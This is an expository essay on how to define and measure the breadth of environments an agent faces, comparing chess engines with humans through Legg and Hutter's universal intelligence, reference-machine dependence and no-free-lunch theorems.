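# How to define and measure the breadth of environments an agent faces, and whether chess engines face narrower ones than humans

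## What it means for an agent to face many environments

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by searching ahead and scoring the positions it reaches. The best engines beat every human player, yet writers on artificial intelligence usually call them narrow and humans general because, they say, humans cope with a wider range of environments. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) treat IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as a prime example of narrow AI because it outplayed humans at chess but could do nothing else. Even the cleverest chess program, they write, could not find its way to city hall. Legg and Hutter (2007) write in *Universal Intelligence* that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people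 reworked it. They offer this as an observation and report no experiment to support it.

In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write on the dangers of advanced AI, defend the idea of general intelligence, which they try to define as the ability to predict and steer in a wider range of environments. They point out that humans fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than sperm whales in vehicles they designed, though no ancestor of ours did either. Deep Blue could not even play checkers. Few people dispute such examples, but "wider range" is hard to define. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that "we can't give you a way of quantifying challenges and environments" that would make the definition formal.

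Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and hold that there is no non-arbitrary way to sort and weight goals and environments. They still think chess machines are narrow compared with us "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". These positions are compatible, because chess machines could be narrower than humans on every reasonable measure even if no single measure is correct. But they do not go through the candidate measures, and without those nobody can check whether the measures agree.

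### Agents, environments and one game of chess

Most formal proposals start from a framework that Legg and Hutter adopt from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with learning from reward. An agent and an environment take turns sending each other symbols. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The environment goes first, and the exchange forms a history, o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ and so on. The agent, written π, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the history so far. The environment, written μ, is a rule that does the same for each possible next observation and reward. The framework can be used to compare engines and people because the definition doesn't specify how either rule works inside, so π can be a program or, in Legg and Hutter's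 example, a human pushing buttons on a keyboard.

How well an agent does in an environment is its value there, the total reward it can expect:

V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

Legg and Hutter bound the total reward by admitting only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The usual alternative is to discount, multiplying a reward i steps away by γ^i, for some γ below 1. But the choice of γ sets a planning horizon. With γ = 0.95, an agent plans about 20 steps ahead, and a win on the fortieth move of a chess game would count for about 0.13 of its full value. Legg and Hutter remark that a horizon of five steps is enough for tic-tac-toe but too short for chess, and they want a measure that does not depend on such a setting.

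Marcus Hutter analyzes games like chess in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007). The agent's actions are its moves and its observations are the opponent's replies, so the opponent is part of the environment. The reward is zero until the game ends. Hutter then scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, which become 1, ½ and 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an engine has White. It observes the starting position with reward 0, moves its king's pawn forward two squares, observes Black doing the same with reward 0, brings out a knight, and continues for perhaps forty moves until it delivers checkmate and receives reward 1. The engine's value in this environment is its chance of winning plus half its chance of drawing.

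In this framework, the environment includes the goal, because it issues the rewards. Chess with the rewards for winning and losing swapped is therefore a different environment μ, even though the board is the same. The environment also includes the opponent, so a game against a beginner and a game against Kasparov are different environments under the same rules. "Chess" is therefore a class of environments, and an agent's value can range from nearly 0 to nearly 1 across it.

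### How a chess engine works

An engine starts from the current position and generates the legal moves, the replies to each, and so on, which gives a tree of possible continuations. It can rarely follow the tree to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and uses an evaluation function to score how promising each position there is. It then works backwards through the tree, taking the highest score where it is to move and the lowest where its opponent is, and plays the move that comes out best. Alpha-beta search avoids much of this computation by skipping branches that can no longer affect the choice. Deep Blue ran this kind of search on purpose-built chips, with an evaluation function that its engineers had assembled by hand with help from grandmasters.

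Today's engines still search, but they now learn how to evaluate positions. In August 2020, the developers of Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, added a small neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions (*Introducing NNUE Evaluation*). They removed the handcrafted evaluation in 2024, with Stockfish 16.1. The Stockfish team (2026) trained Stockfish 19, released in September, on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from another engine, Leela. Stockfish 18 could search more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware, and even on old machines it was stronger than any human.

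The search and the network deal only with chess. Stockfish 19 prints an error message and shuts down if another program sends it an invalid position or command.

### Three things "the environments it faces" can mean

The phrase covers at least three different sets, and people who argue about generality tend to move between them.

An agent's *encountered set* consists of the environments it actually meets in use. For Stockfish, these are the games and positions that people and other programs give it. The millions of positions it searches each second do not count, because it generates them itself rather than receiving them from the environment. For a human, the set includes kitchens, arguments, tax forms and the occasional chess game. One could still call the engine's set more varied in one respect, because copies of Stockfish on many computers surely meet more different chess positions in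 a day than one person does in a lifetime.

The *selection set* consists of the environments that training, design or evolution shaped the agent for. Stockfish's developers chose its set and can widen it. For version 15.1, they extended the training data to Fischer random chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The engine gained up to 50 Elo points of playing strength in the variant where each side has its own shuffle, and it also improved at standard chess. No one chose the human selection set, and it contained no chess. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, our distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering task harder than making a spear.

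Finally, the *competence set* consists of the environments in which the agent's value reaches a stated threshold. Humans and engines differ most clearly in this set. Humans play chess, build submarines and fill in tax forms, none of which figured in their evolution, so the human competence set extends far outside the evolutionary selection set. Stockfish's competence set probably also extends somewhat beyond its training positions, but as far as anyone knows it includes only chess.

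That comparison depends on where we say the agent begins. If the human agent is a newborn, then chess lessons are part of the history it learns from, and its later skill at chess is evidence of reach beyond what selection prepared it for. If the agent is an adult grandmaster, years of practice have already shaped it, and chess belongs to its selection set just as it belongs to Stockfish's. We face the same choice with the engine, because the Stockfish that people download is a finished player, whereas the procedure that trained it is a kind of learner. Yudkowsky and Soares compare learners when they call AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, more general than Deep Blue because a variant of AlphaGo's algorithm also learned to play record-breaking chess and to excel at Atari video games. Comparing a human infant with a finished engine, or a finished grandmaster with a training algorithm, would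 bias the result, because one agent is a learner and the other is already trained.

How broad an agent's environments are also depends on whether its tools count. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list the deep sea, along with interstellar space and the centre of a star, among the places that would quickly defeat a human being's plans. Yudkowsky and Soares list the deep sea among the human successes. Both are right because the first pair are describing a single person dropped into the water, while the second are describing a species with centuries to prepare and steel to build with.

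The same distinctions help with a public quarrel that The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner then leaving Meta, said that human generality is an illusion. As proof, he said that people are terrible at chess because they lack the memory to explore the tree of moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. Hassabis found it striking that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, and added that a brain can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

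*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues at length that humans, with finite time, memory and attention, handle only a tiny sliver of all possible problems. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player ever, who it says is not good at chess compared with the best computers. The argument seems correct, but the everyday claim can still hold, because that sliver can be far larger than the part a chess engine handles. The paper compares the human competence set with all possible problems, and Hassabis compares it with the human selection set, so neither compares human breadth with a chess engine's.

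### What a comparison needs

That comparison requires choosing an environment class, a rule for when two environments count as the same, a threshold for success and a weighting.

The environment class is the set of environments under consideration, and the choice of class can by itself determine which agent succeeds more widely. If the class is standard chess games against human opponents, Stockfish succeeds in almost all of them and most people succeed in perhaps half. If the class is errands in a town, Stockfish succeeds in none. Legg and Hutter try to avoid favouring any agent by including every environment that a computer could simulate, and they base their universal intelligence score on this class. They don't include all conceivable environments because some have no finite description and most have no structure for an agent to learn.

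The rule for when two environments count as the same is probably the hardest of the four. Hutter observes that a chess-playing agent might see the board through a camera and move the pieces with a robotic arm, which could knock them over. His theory covers those versions equally well, but someone has to decide whether they are the same environment as chess by typed moves, the only version Stockfish could play by itself. David Poole and Alan Mackworth point out in the textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments* that whatever does not affect an agent's inputs cannot affect its actions. An engine that receives only moves therefore faces the same environment in a tournament hall in Oslo as in one in Chennai, while the person across the board faces two. If we count only the environments an agent's inputs can distinguish, the engine comes out narrow almost by definition. If we count them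 from outside, the engine and the person face the same environment in each hall.

An environment may contain chance, so a μ that draws a game at random and then plays it is one environment. A μ that lasts eighty years and contains a whole human life is also one environment. Taken literally, the formalism therefore gives the unhelpful result that the human and the engine each face exactly one environment. To count more than one, we have to divide the history into episodes. Hutter does this for chess, where a series of games splits into separate, identical factors, but a human life has no such obvious dividing points.

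The threshold determines what counts as coping. Carlsen copes with chess if he has to beat strong amateurs, but not if he has to beat Stockfish. The threshold also has to vary between environments, since some are harsher than others. Against a perfect opponent, the best attainable result may be a draw, so a flawless agent could earn a value of only ½, which a mediocre player could match or exceed against a beginner.

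A weighting sets how much each environment counts. It would be unnecessary if the human could do everything the engine can do and more, because the engine's competence set would then lie inside the human's, and the human's would be larger on any sensible measure. This may be roughly true when the threshold for competence is low, such as finishing a legal game at a human pace. It fails when the threshold is high, because Stockfish wins games that no human can win. The two sets then overlap, but neither contains the other. Both can easily be infinite, in which case counting their members does not help, so the verdict depends on the weights. The objection from Chilson and Schwitzgebel applies here, because they expect that for any proposed weighting, another that is about as plausible would give a very different result.

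## Averaging over all computable environments, and what this says about chess engines

Legg and Hutter propose totalling an agent's performance across all computable environments, with a weighting that gives simple environments more weight than complex ones and doesn't refer to any culture, species or game. They call this total the agent's universal intelligence, and it is probably the best-known attempt to turn "a wide range of environments" into a number. They argue that Deep Blue's total is very low. If they are right, the everyday claim that chess computers are narrow follows from their formula.

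### From a class of environments to a single score

Legg and Hutter use E for the class of environments that a computer could simulate. E includes environments that behave randomly, because the definition requires only that a program can calculate the probabilities. For example, no program can print a typical endless sequence of coin flips, but a very short one can calculate that heads and tails each have probability ½. E has infinitely many members, with no upper limit on their complexity, and according to Legg and Hutter nothing in known physics falls outside it.

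Because total reward is capped, no environment can dominate the sum by giving larger rewards. Chess meets this condition naturally. A human life seems not to, since there is no limit on the good things that can happen to someone. The paper's answer is that rewards come from something that interprets events, as a nervous system turns a burn into pain, rather than from the universe itself, and that the cap applies to the interpreter.

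An average of an agent's values over infinitely many environments has to give some environments more weight than others. The weights must add up to one, but equal weights would add up to infinity if they were positive and to zero if they were all zero.

To decide which, Legg and Hutter look at the problem from the agent's side. An agent does not know which environment it is in, and many hypotheses usually fit what it has observed so far. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next. People say 10 because they prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter regard this preference as part of intelligence and want a measure that rewards it on average. A measure does this if it gives simpler environments more weight.

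An environment's simplicity does not determine how easy it is here. They describe an environment where actions and observations are related in complex ways, but the agent gets the maximum reward whatever it does, so it can solve the environment perfectly by doing nothing.

Kolmogorov complexity gives "simple" a precise meaning. The complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a trillion random bits almost always have high complexity because very few strings of that length have a program much shorter than themselves. For an environment μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes its rule.

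Each bit of a program has two possible states, so Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each additional bit. Environment μ then has weight 2^−K(μ), which is also the chance that K(μ) flips of a fair coin would spell out its shortest program. The reference machine accepts only programs that mark their own end, so no program is the beginning of a longer one. A theorem called Kraft's inequality then guarantees that all the weights together come to at most 1. Multiplying each weight by the agent's value and adding up gives the score:

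Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

Υ lies between 0 and 1. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. No algorithm can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate the exact Υ of an engine or a person. The highest possible Υ belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer can run. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, weights each by simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

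K depends on the reference machine, but the invariance theorem limits how much. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running an interpreter, a program that translates between them. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, changing machines adds at most 500 bits to the complexity of any object, which is negligible when that complexity is millions of bits. The choice of machine affects the weights much more, because they are exponential in K and an extra 500 bits divides an environment's weight by 2^500.

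### Deep Blue and the table learner

Deep Blue's value at chess is very high, but chess is a complex environment, so its weight, 2^−K(chess), is small. Deep Blue's value is low in all other environments because it only plays chess. Its Υ must therefore be very low. Legg and Hutter compare it with a basic learner that keeps a table of what it has observed, what it did next and how much reward followed. This learner takes the action with the best record for the current observation nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. It can exploit some regularity in a great many environments, including very simple ones in which Deep Blue exploits none. Legg and Hutter conclude that the table learner has the higher universal intelligence.

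The opponent is part of the environment, so it affects the environment's weight as well as Deep Blue's value. An opponent that moves at random adds little to the length of the program, whereas a strong one adds a lot. Among chess environments, the formula therefore gives most weight to games against weak opponents, which most human players also win. Deep Blue does better than humans only against strong opponents, and the formula gives those games almost no weight.

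On a machine with a bare instruction set, chess surely has a small weight. If the shortest program for the rules and a simple opponent took 4,000 bits, the weight would be about 10^−1204. But the same reasoning applies to the environments in which humans excel. A program for a kitchen, including the physics, food and people, would almost certainly be longer than one for chess. Cooking a meal or building a submarine would then add even less to a human's Υ than chess adds to Deep Blue's.

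The difference between the two scores comes almost entirely from environments with very short programs, such as one with two buttons where only one gives a reward. Legg and Hutter expect a human to do well in extremely simple environments but are unsure about more complex ones. They note that much of the brain is specialised for input from the human senses, and that a person's universal intelligence may not be that high compared with some learning algorithms. A commenter on the forum post *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* has the same doubt, because humans evolved for environments that have existed on Earth, not for arbitrary ones. The measure therefore does not obviously favour humans, and where it does, the variety of human life has little to do with it.

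Deep Blue could still have high value in some environments outside chess. An agent in this framework must have a response to every possible history, and Deep Blue has none to a history that is not a chess game, so someone has to supply one, say by making it repeat a single symbol. It would then get full reward in any environment that gives full reward regardless of the action, as Legg and Hutter point out for an agent that acts at random. It would also do well in any environment that rewards that symbol. Some of these environments are among the simplest in E, so Deep Blue's Υ is probably close to that of other agents that learn nothing, rather than close to zero.

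The table learner would probably still score higher, but perhaps not by much, because capped rewards favour speed. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward whenever it switches between two actions, and the reward at step k is 2^−k. Each reward is as large as all later rewards together, so an agent that misses the first ten loses 99.9 percent of the total. An agent that happened to alternate from the start would collect the full total without having learned anything. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) that lucky early choices in simple environments may count for more than good choices in very difficult ones.

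The comparison also matches the table learner, which is a learning algorithm, with Stockfish, which has already been trained. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn against a similar mismatch in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter. They write that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training algorithm rather than with the trained model. By that standard, the table learner should be compared with the procedure that trains Stockfish.

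With a simple reference machine, it is still plausible that Deep Blue scores below most things that learn. But this argument depends on chess being complex, and how complex chess is varies with the choice of reference machine.

### A machine on which chess is the simplest environment

Hibbard proves that a suitable machine can make any chosen environment decide the score. His Proposition 1 states that for any environment μ and any margin ε above zero, there is a universal machine on which every agent π satisfies

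V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + ε

The proof builds the machine. Take an ordinary universal machine U₀, and take chess against a fixed, fairly strong opponent as the chosen environment. For ε = 0.01, choose a whole number n with 2^−n below 0.01. The smallest that works is n = 7, since 2^−7 is about 0.008. The new machine treats programs as follows:

- The one-bit program "1" runs chess.
- Any program that starts with between one and seven 0s and then a 1 runs forever and produces nothing.
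- If a program starts with eight 0s, the machine drops them and runs the rest exactly as U₀ would.

Chess now has a one-bit program and therefore weight ½. Every other environment takes at least eight more bits to specify than it did on U₀, so their combined weight is less than 0.01. An agent's score is therefore half its chess value plus less than 0.01 from everything else.

Suppose that an engine has value 0.95 in this chess environment and a human has value 0.3. The engine then scores between 0.475 and 0.485, and the human between 0.15 and 0.16. Even if the human can learn languages and run a company, and the engine fails at everything but chess, the engine still scores much higher. Legg and Hutter's own ranking also reverses, because a table learner that loses nearly all its chess games scores barely above zero. The human would be far ahead if the same construction used errands in a town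 instead of chess.

The new machine is universal because it can run anything U₀ can run with eight extra bits. U₀ can simulate the new machine using an interpreter that contains the rules of chess and the opponent. The invariance theorem therefore holds, but it doesn't prevent the ranking of agents from changing. Legg and Hutter warned that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

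*Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that the probabilities two universal machines assign differ by at most constant factors in each direction, and that theorists in this field prove only results that hold for every universal machine. The ranking of two agents rarely holds for every machine. If each machine can imitate the other with c extra bits, switching machines can raise or lower an agent's score by a factor of up to 2^c, so one agent is sure to stay ahead only if its score is more than 2^(2c) times the other's. For c = 8, about the size of one letter of text, that means more than 65,536 times. But if the environment that always gives the full reward has a 10-bit program, every agent scores at least 1/1,024. No agent can then score more than 1,024 times as much as another, so the theorem's guarantee would never apply to any pair of agents.

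### Every agent can come close to the top

An agent still has to be good at something to score well on Hibbard's machine, but Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, under other weights, an agent can score almost as high as possible without being good at anything. Their proof uses the fact that shifting most of the weight in a valid set onto one computable environment produces another valid set.

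For any policy that a computer can carry out, such as repeating one symbol forever, there is an environment that behaves like the weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows that policy. From the first deviation onward, it gives no reward. If this environment has nearly all the weight, an agent that deviates loses nearly all its future reward, except where the policy would have received little more anyway. The policy therefore scores within ε of the best score that any agent can reach under those weights. Leike and Hutter remark that "do nothing" can be the most intelligent policy, save for some ε. With suitable weights, Stockfish can also score within ε of the best, and so can a grandmaster, if a computer could in principle simulate one.

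Even AIXI can score near the bottom. Leike and Hutter take AIXI's first action and define an environment in which that action leads to zero reward forever and any other action leads to full reward. If this environment has a weight of 1 − ε, AIXI scores at most ε, while agents that start differently score at least 1 − ε. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter is an inventor of both AIXI and the measure. Prediction depends less on the choice of machine, because changing the machine adds only a bounded number of mistakes for a predictor of computable sequences. Leike and Hutter show that no such theorem can hold for AIXI, because it may never explore enough to correct a bad starting assumption.

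Any overall ranking of Stockfish and a human across all computable environments needs weights on the environments, because each does better than the other in some of them. Leike and Hutter prove that, within this class, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. For example, there are chess positions in which Stockfish and Magnus Carlsen would choose different moves. One computable environment replays the game up to such a position, then gives high reward forever if the agent plays Stockfish's move and no reward if it does not. Stockfish does better there, and Carlsen does better in another environment that rewards his move instead.

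### Attempts to choose a fair machine

Nobody seriously proposes using these machines. Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, and the usual reply is to allow only natural machines, but "natural" is hard to define. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the number of states and symbols in the machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by simplicity using what was in effect a random walk among them. The walk would move more often between machines with a short interpreter between them, and the machines it visited most would count as simplest. Leike and Hutter report that the attempt failed because the walk has no stable long-run distribution.

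They also consider a rule that admits only machines with short interpreters to and from some standard machine. It would exclude Hibbard's chess machine if describing chess takes more bits than the rule allows. It would more easily exclude a machine that favours Stockfish, because the interpreter would have to contain Stockfish. But it would admit a machine that favours endless repetition of one symbol. According to Leike and Hutter's list of interpreter sizes, a machine that favours a given policy takes only slightly more bits to describe than the policy itself, and the interpreter in the other direction takes about 7 bits for ε = 0.01. The rule also depends on a standard machine, which still has to be chosen.

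*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* argues in its comments that the machine's influence fades as environments become more complex. It proposes building in as much knowledge of the actual universe as possible, which leaves only complex environments, and using a very simple reference language such as the lambda calculus. This would probably reduce the problem. But the built-in knowledge would then largely determine which environments count, so people who disagree about the weights would instead disagree about what knowledge to build in.

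Averaging over all universal machines does not remove the choice either. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that any average giving some weight to every universal machine yields a distribution that a single universal machine could also produce. Different averages can give different distributions, so one still has to choose how much each machine counts. Young's theorem is about prediction, not agents' scores, but the weights in Υ come from the same theory. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one minimal machine as an obvious meeting point and add a personal programming language through an interpreter. Agreement would make scores comparable but would give no reason to think them correct.

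A more radical choice is to use a language model as the reference machine, as *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) does to grade the difficulty of test questions. Programs are then prompts in ordinary language. A prompt's length is the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's probabilities, so predictable wording takes fewer bits than surprising wording. "The kings and queens of England" is a short program on such a machine, although a bare machine would have to store the whole list. The paper applies the method to sequences, not to interactive environments. If the method were extended to games, chess would probably count as simple, because a few words name it. Legg and Hutter's premise that chess is complex would then fail on a machine that nobody had designed to produce that result. Simplicity would also depend on what people write about, whereas Legg and Hutter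 wanted a measure independent of any culture or species.

Hibbard first tries limiting the measure to environments with between L and H internal states, dividing the weight for each size equally among all environments of that size. If L is large, no single environment can account for half of the total, so a chess machine can no longer get a high score from chess alone. But a great many of these equally weighted environments have no pattern to learn, and Hibbard proves that under one further condition every agent gets the same score.

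The final proposal is to write environments in an ordinary programming language, with numerical variables and lower and upper limits on program length. Such languages were designed for general use, so there is little reason to suspect them of favouring one agent, and Hibbard expects numerical operations to give more weight to environments that resemble the physical world. This seems the most practical of the remedies, but it still gives no theorem about which agents would score higher. Someone also has to choose the language, and one with a chess module in its standard library would again make the program for chess short.

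Some critics object to the preference for simplicity itself. Hibbard observes that Occam's razor is a reason to prefer short answers, but the programs in this formula serve as questions, and longer programs are harder questions. One could therefore argue for giving longer programs more weight, at least up to some length. In the version published in 2009, Hibbard adds that reviewers had discouraged this point. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a motive for the formula. According to *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025), any such weighted sum assumes that one can meaningfully compare environments and combine them on a single scale, an assumption Chilson and Schwitzgebel would reject.

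Recent users of the measure tend to narrow it. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. This makes a score practical to compute, but someone has to choose the list and the weights. Genewein and colleagues say that they do not use the score literally, and they concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. For readers who find the class of all computable tasks too broad, they suggest limiting it to tasks of current and future human interest. Stockfish would almost certainly score below an ordinary person on a broad list of that kind, but the result would depend a good deal on the choice of class, because the list would contain things people do or want done.

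### Why a high score need not mean breadth

Even if the weights were agreed, Υ would measure average performance rather than breadth. If the weights are scaled to add up to 1, a specialist with value 1 in environments that hold half the weight and value 0 in the rest scores ½, the same as a generalist with value ½ everywhere. If coping with an environment requires a value of at least 0.6, the specialist copes with half of the class by weight and the generalist with none of it. If 0.4 is enough, the generalist copes with all of it and the specialist still with half.

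A very high score requires an agent to do fairly well across most of the weight, but that weight may sit in very few environments. An agent that scores 0.9 on this scale must reach a value of at least ½ in environments that together hold at least 0.8 of the weight, because full marks on 0.8 of the weight and values just under ½ on the rest would total just under 0.9. Hibbard notes that on any machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. Leike and Hutter give an extreme case, in which an environment with weight 0.999 gives full reward forever after one first action and nothing after the other. Any agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, even if it fails in every environment that requires more than that. The engine on Hibbard's chess machine is a milder case, since at least 97 percent of its score comes from chess.

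## What the no-free-lunch theorems imply about breadth

Counting every environment in a finite set equally avoids weights based on simplicity and needs no reference machine, but it makes all agents equally good on average. Mathematicians have proved this for search, for learning and for agents. They call the results no-free-lunch theorems because a method that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others.

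### The smallest case

The best-known version concerns search. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set of points and an unknown function that gives each point one of finitely many values. A search method queries a point, learns its value, and uses everything it has learned so far to choose the next point. A performance measure turns the list of values into a score, such as the highest value found. Let N(a, m, k) be the number of functions on which method a has score k after m queries. Then for any two methods a and b,

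N(a, m, k) = N(b, m, k) for every m and k

The theorem assumes that every possible function counts equally and that no method tries the same point twice. The score can depend only on the values found, not on computing time. So a method that walks uphill finds high points no faster, on average, than one that walks downhill.

Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three points, A, B and C, so there are eight possible functions. The task is to find a 1 within two queries. Whichever point a method queries first, four of the eight functions have a 1 there. If it finds a 0, it queries a different point, which has a 1 in two of the remaining four functions. Every such method therefore succeeds on six of the eight functions, or with probability 3/4 if all eight are equally likely. Planning cannot help, because a 0 at one point gives no information about the others.

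Now suppose we know that the values never decrease from A to C. That leaves four functions, 000, 001, 011 and 111, and the starting point of the search matters a great deal.

| Functions | C has a 1 | A has a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The four non-decreasing ones | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| The other four (100, 010, 110, 101) | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All eight | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Starting at C is a good idea on the non-decreasing functions and an equally bad one on the rest.

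The theorem applies to breadth as well as average performance, because any two search methods achieve a given score on the same number of functions. Their competence sets therefore contain the same number of functions, whatever score we require for competence.

The result depends partly on the ban on repeated queries. A method that keeps no record of what it has tried, and queries A twice, finds a 1 with probability only 1/2. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) explains more generally that methods that revisit points break a symmetry on which the theorem depends. So remembering what one has already tried helps even with no knowledge of the problem.

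### From search methods to agents

Hibbard extends the result to agents that do more than query points, such as chess players and cooks, whose actions change what happens next. His Proposition 2 covers finite environments, all weighted equally, in which a table fixes the next state, the observation and the reward for every combination of state and action. If no environment ever returns to a state it has left, every agent gets the same score, the plain average of the possible rewards. For example, if the rewards are 0, ½ and 1, every agent scores ½.

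The proof works by pairing environments. For any state and action, each environment that gives reward 0 there is paired with the one environment whose table is the same except that it gives reward 1. The agent cannot tell the two apart until it collects that reward, so it reaches the state at the same time and with the same probability in both. It cannot use the difference afterwards because the state never recurs. At every step, therefore, all rewards are equally likely whatever the agent does.

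Hibbard argues that the physical universe meets the condition that states never recur, because some irreversible process is always going on somewhere. A game of chess also meets it if the state includes the record of moves, because the move count keeps rising even when a position repeats.

Stockfish, Magnus Carlsen and a program that moves at random would all score the same on average across these environments. Rewards in a typical one are effectively random, so checkmate has no higher expected reward than a blunder. A lifetime of experience in kitchens wouldn't help a person either, because in these environments the past carries no information about the future.

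As with the specialist and the generalist earlier, equal averages don't guarantee equal breadth. An agent that flips a coin to choose between two buttons gets a middling value wherever only one button gives a reward. It therefore copes with more environments than an agent that always presses the left button if the threshold is low, and with fewer if the threshold is high. This difference comes from hedging, not skill. Hibbard's pairing argument shows that, at any given threshold, all agents that don't randomise cope with the same number of environments. Under a uniform average, then, neither the human nor the engine is broader in any sense people mean when they call one general and the other narrow.

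Hibbard also wondered whether some reference machine would make all agents tie, or nearly tie, on Legg and Hutter's score. A machine could do this if the score summed over programs. But the score sums over behaviours, so environments that behave identically count only once, and many of the environments in Proposition 2 behave identically.

### When some methods are better than others

In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that a set of functions produces a tie when all members count equally if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that if the set contains a function, it also contains every function you can make by shuffling that function's values among the points. The set of non-decreasing functions fails this test, since shuffling 001 gives 100. A set that contains only one function also fails, unless the function has the same value everywhere.

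Closed sets are rare. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, give a formula for counting them. In the three-point case, a closed set must contain either all or none of the functions with a given number of 1s, so only 15 of the 255 nonempty sets are closed. With eight points, 511 of about 10^77 are closed.

Closed sets are rare, but they might still be the ones that matter, so Igel and Toussaint give reasons to think that realistic problems are not closed. One is that nearby points usually have similar values. For example, two oven temperatures a degree apart will not give a perfect cake and a burnt one, but they could if we shuffled the results among the temperatures. Any set of problems that rules out such jumps is not closed, so some method must do better on it than another by some measure. The argument does not establish how much better,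 and Igel and Toussaint promise only a "free appetizer".

In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) tested all 24 fixed orders of querying four points on all 16 functions. The orders tied over the full set of functions, as the theorem requires. Sroka then made new benchmarks by adding and subtracting the same functions, and some orders consistently ranked above others on these. People who build a benchmark can therefore favour some methods without meaning to.

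Unequal weights often break the tie as well, but not always. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint prove that all methods tie exactly when any two functions that are shuffles of each other have the same probability. For example, if 111 has half the probability and the other seven functions share the rest equally, every method finds a 1 more often than before, but all methods still tie.

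Weighting by simplicity lets some learners do better on average than others, at least in classification, where a learner sees the correct labels of some items and guesses the rest. If there are two labels and every possible labeling counts equally, every learner gets half of its guesses wrong on average. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that this uniform assumption is strange. It makes a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

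They then weight the problems by simplicity and construct a learner that gets fewer than half wrong. Suppose the labels of all but k items are known and are all 1. There are 2^k ways to label the rest. Under the simplicity weighting, the probability that every label is 1 stays above a fixed positive value however many items there are, while the probability of each alternative shrinks towards zero. The learner guesses 1 in this case and is nearly always right. In all other cases it can do at least as well as chance, so overall it beats chance.

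Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because it does not show that the learner beats chance by much. They also limit it to classification and say that optimisation is more complicated because the choice of action affects what one observes. Actions also affect observations in both chess and daily life.

### Chess and self-play

Self-play, in which players train against each other to produce a champion that then meets an outside opponent, is another exception. Wolpert and Macready's *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005) shows that some methods of self-play are better than others even when averaged over all possible games. The champion's move is scored by the worst payoff that any reply can inflict, and training may never have sampled that payoff. The 1997 theorem therefore does not apply, because it requires a score that depends only on the values sampled.

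In their example, a player has two moves, an opponent has two replies to each, and every payoff is ½ or 1, which makes 16 possible games. Training has sampled one reply to each move and found a payoff of ½ for move 1 and 1 for move 2. Four games fit these results. Move 1 guarantees ½ in all four, while move 2 guarantees 1 in two of them and ½ in the other two, an average of ¾. Move 2 is therefore better by ¼ on average and, in this case, never worse. The average gap is still ¼ if the opponent knows only a quarter of the payoffs and otherwise guesses, since move 2 is then worth 7/8 and move 1 is worth 5/8.

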